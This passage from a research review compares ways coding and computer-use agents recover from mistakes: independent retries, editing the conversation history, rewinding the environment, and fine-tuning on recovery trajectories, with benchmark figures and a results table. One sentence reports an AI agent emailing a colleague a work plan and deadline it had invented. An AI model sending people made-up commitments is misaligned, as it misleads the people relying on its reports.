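There is little evidence for that assumption. Yang uses results from Verdent, a company whose coding agent solved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If each attempt independently had a 76.1% chance of solving an issue, three attempts would solve 98.6% of them. Yang explains the shortfall by setting p₁ to 11.3%, but a model with one adjustable number can always match one result of this kind.

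Differences in difficulty between issues could also explain this result. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the issues, never solves 17.1%, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 13.6%. It would score 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with three, even without contamination. In Yang's data, another coding agent, USEagent, solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh ones. If each attempt had independently had a 33.2% chance of solving any issue, five attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes the shortfall to differences in difficulty, but does not allow for them in the Verdent result.

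Yang and Gumaan also mean different things by a retry. Yang clears a whole attempt and treats the next one as a new random draw. Gumaan deletes one failed step, and because his models always produce their most likely output, the same history leads to the same mistake. With random sampling, a clean retry could go differently, and Nam and colleagues note that models sometimes do better in a fresh session. Clearing the history therefore makes sense when the next attempt is likely to differ and the agent loses little by forgetting the last one. Otherwise, it seems better to follow Gumaan's advice and change the history after a failure without adding the text of the failed call.

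### What editing the history cannot fix

An edit can remove information the agent needs for its next step. For example, a message that a date was in the wrong format is of limited use if the agent can no longer see the date it wrote. Gumaan expects descriptions to work worst for mistakes like this, which involve a particular value. Editing also requires knowing which turns are wrong. This is easy when a tool returns an error, but much harder for the hidden mistakes in CUA-Recovery.

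Editing the history also leaves the environment unchanged, as *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out. Deleting the yamllint agent's third turn would hide where the bad edit came from but leave the edit in place. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *AgentRewind* by saving the history and the environment together, so the agent can return both to an earlier point while keeping information from its failed attempts. This raised success rates and partial progress on long engineering tasks compared with the other methods they tested.

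Rewinding works only for things the software controls. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent counted nine award categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies. In another, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a work plan and deadline that it had made up. An agent can follow up with a second order or an apology, but only if it remembers the mistake.

### Does training do better than editing?

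*Contextual Drag* provides the closest direct comparison between training a model and editing its history. In tests of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, failed drafts in the history lowered performance by 10–20%. Fine-tuning models to handle such drafts and cleaning up the history both helped, but neither fully restored performance. The tests used reasoning problems rather than long agent tasks, so they don't show which method is better when an agent has also changed files or sent messages.

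Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on training agents, although they didn't compare training with editing the history. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recovery trajectories, with the mistakes as context and only the recoveries as targets. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks.

| Training | Inherited errors noticed | Original tasks solved from a clean start |
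|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery trajectories | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The model clearly learned more from recovery data than from ordinary successes. But it also did much better from a clean start, so general improvement at the tasks could account for part of its gain after errors. Full recovery remained rare. When the model took over immediately after one of the original model's mistakes, it completed 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps after the mistake, it completed none.

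The training also helped with other agents' mistakes, but mainly recent ones. The trained model completed 16.6% of tasks when it took over from Kimi-K3 immediately after a mistake, compared with 11.6% when Kimi-K3 continued. At 20 steps after the mistake, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% compared with the trained model's 15.2%. These tests used mistakes by the original model and other agents, so they don't show how the trained model handles its own new mistakes.

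Editing the history can only bring out abilities the model already has. *Lost in Recovery* says this of its own method, which prompts agents to restore an earlier state, and warns that weaker agents may drift further off course when they try. Training can add the missing ability, but a change to a file remains until the agent undoes it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* combines the two by using reinforcement learning to train an agent that can abandon an unproductive path, rewind the environment and continue with a summary of what it learned. Measuring each part's contribution would require testing the same agent with training alone, with rewinding alone, and with both.
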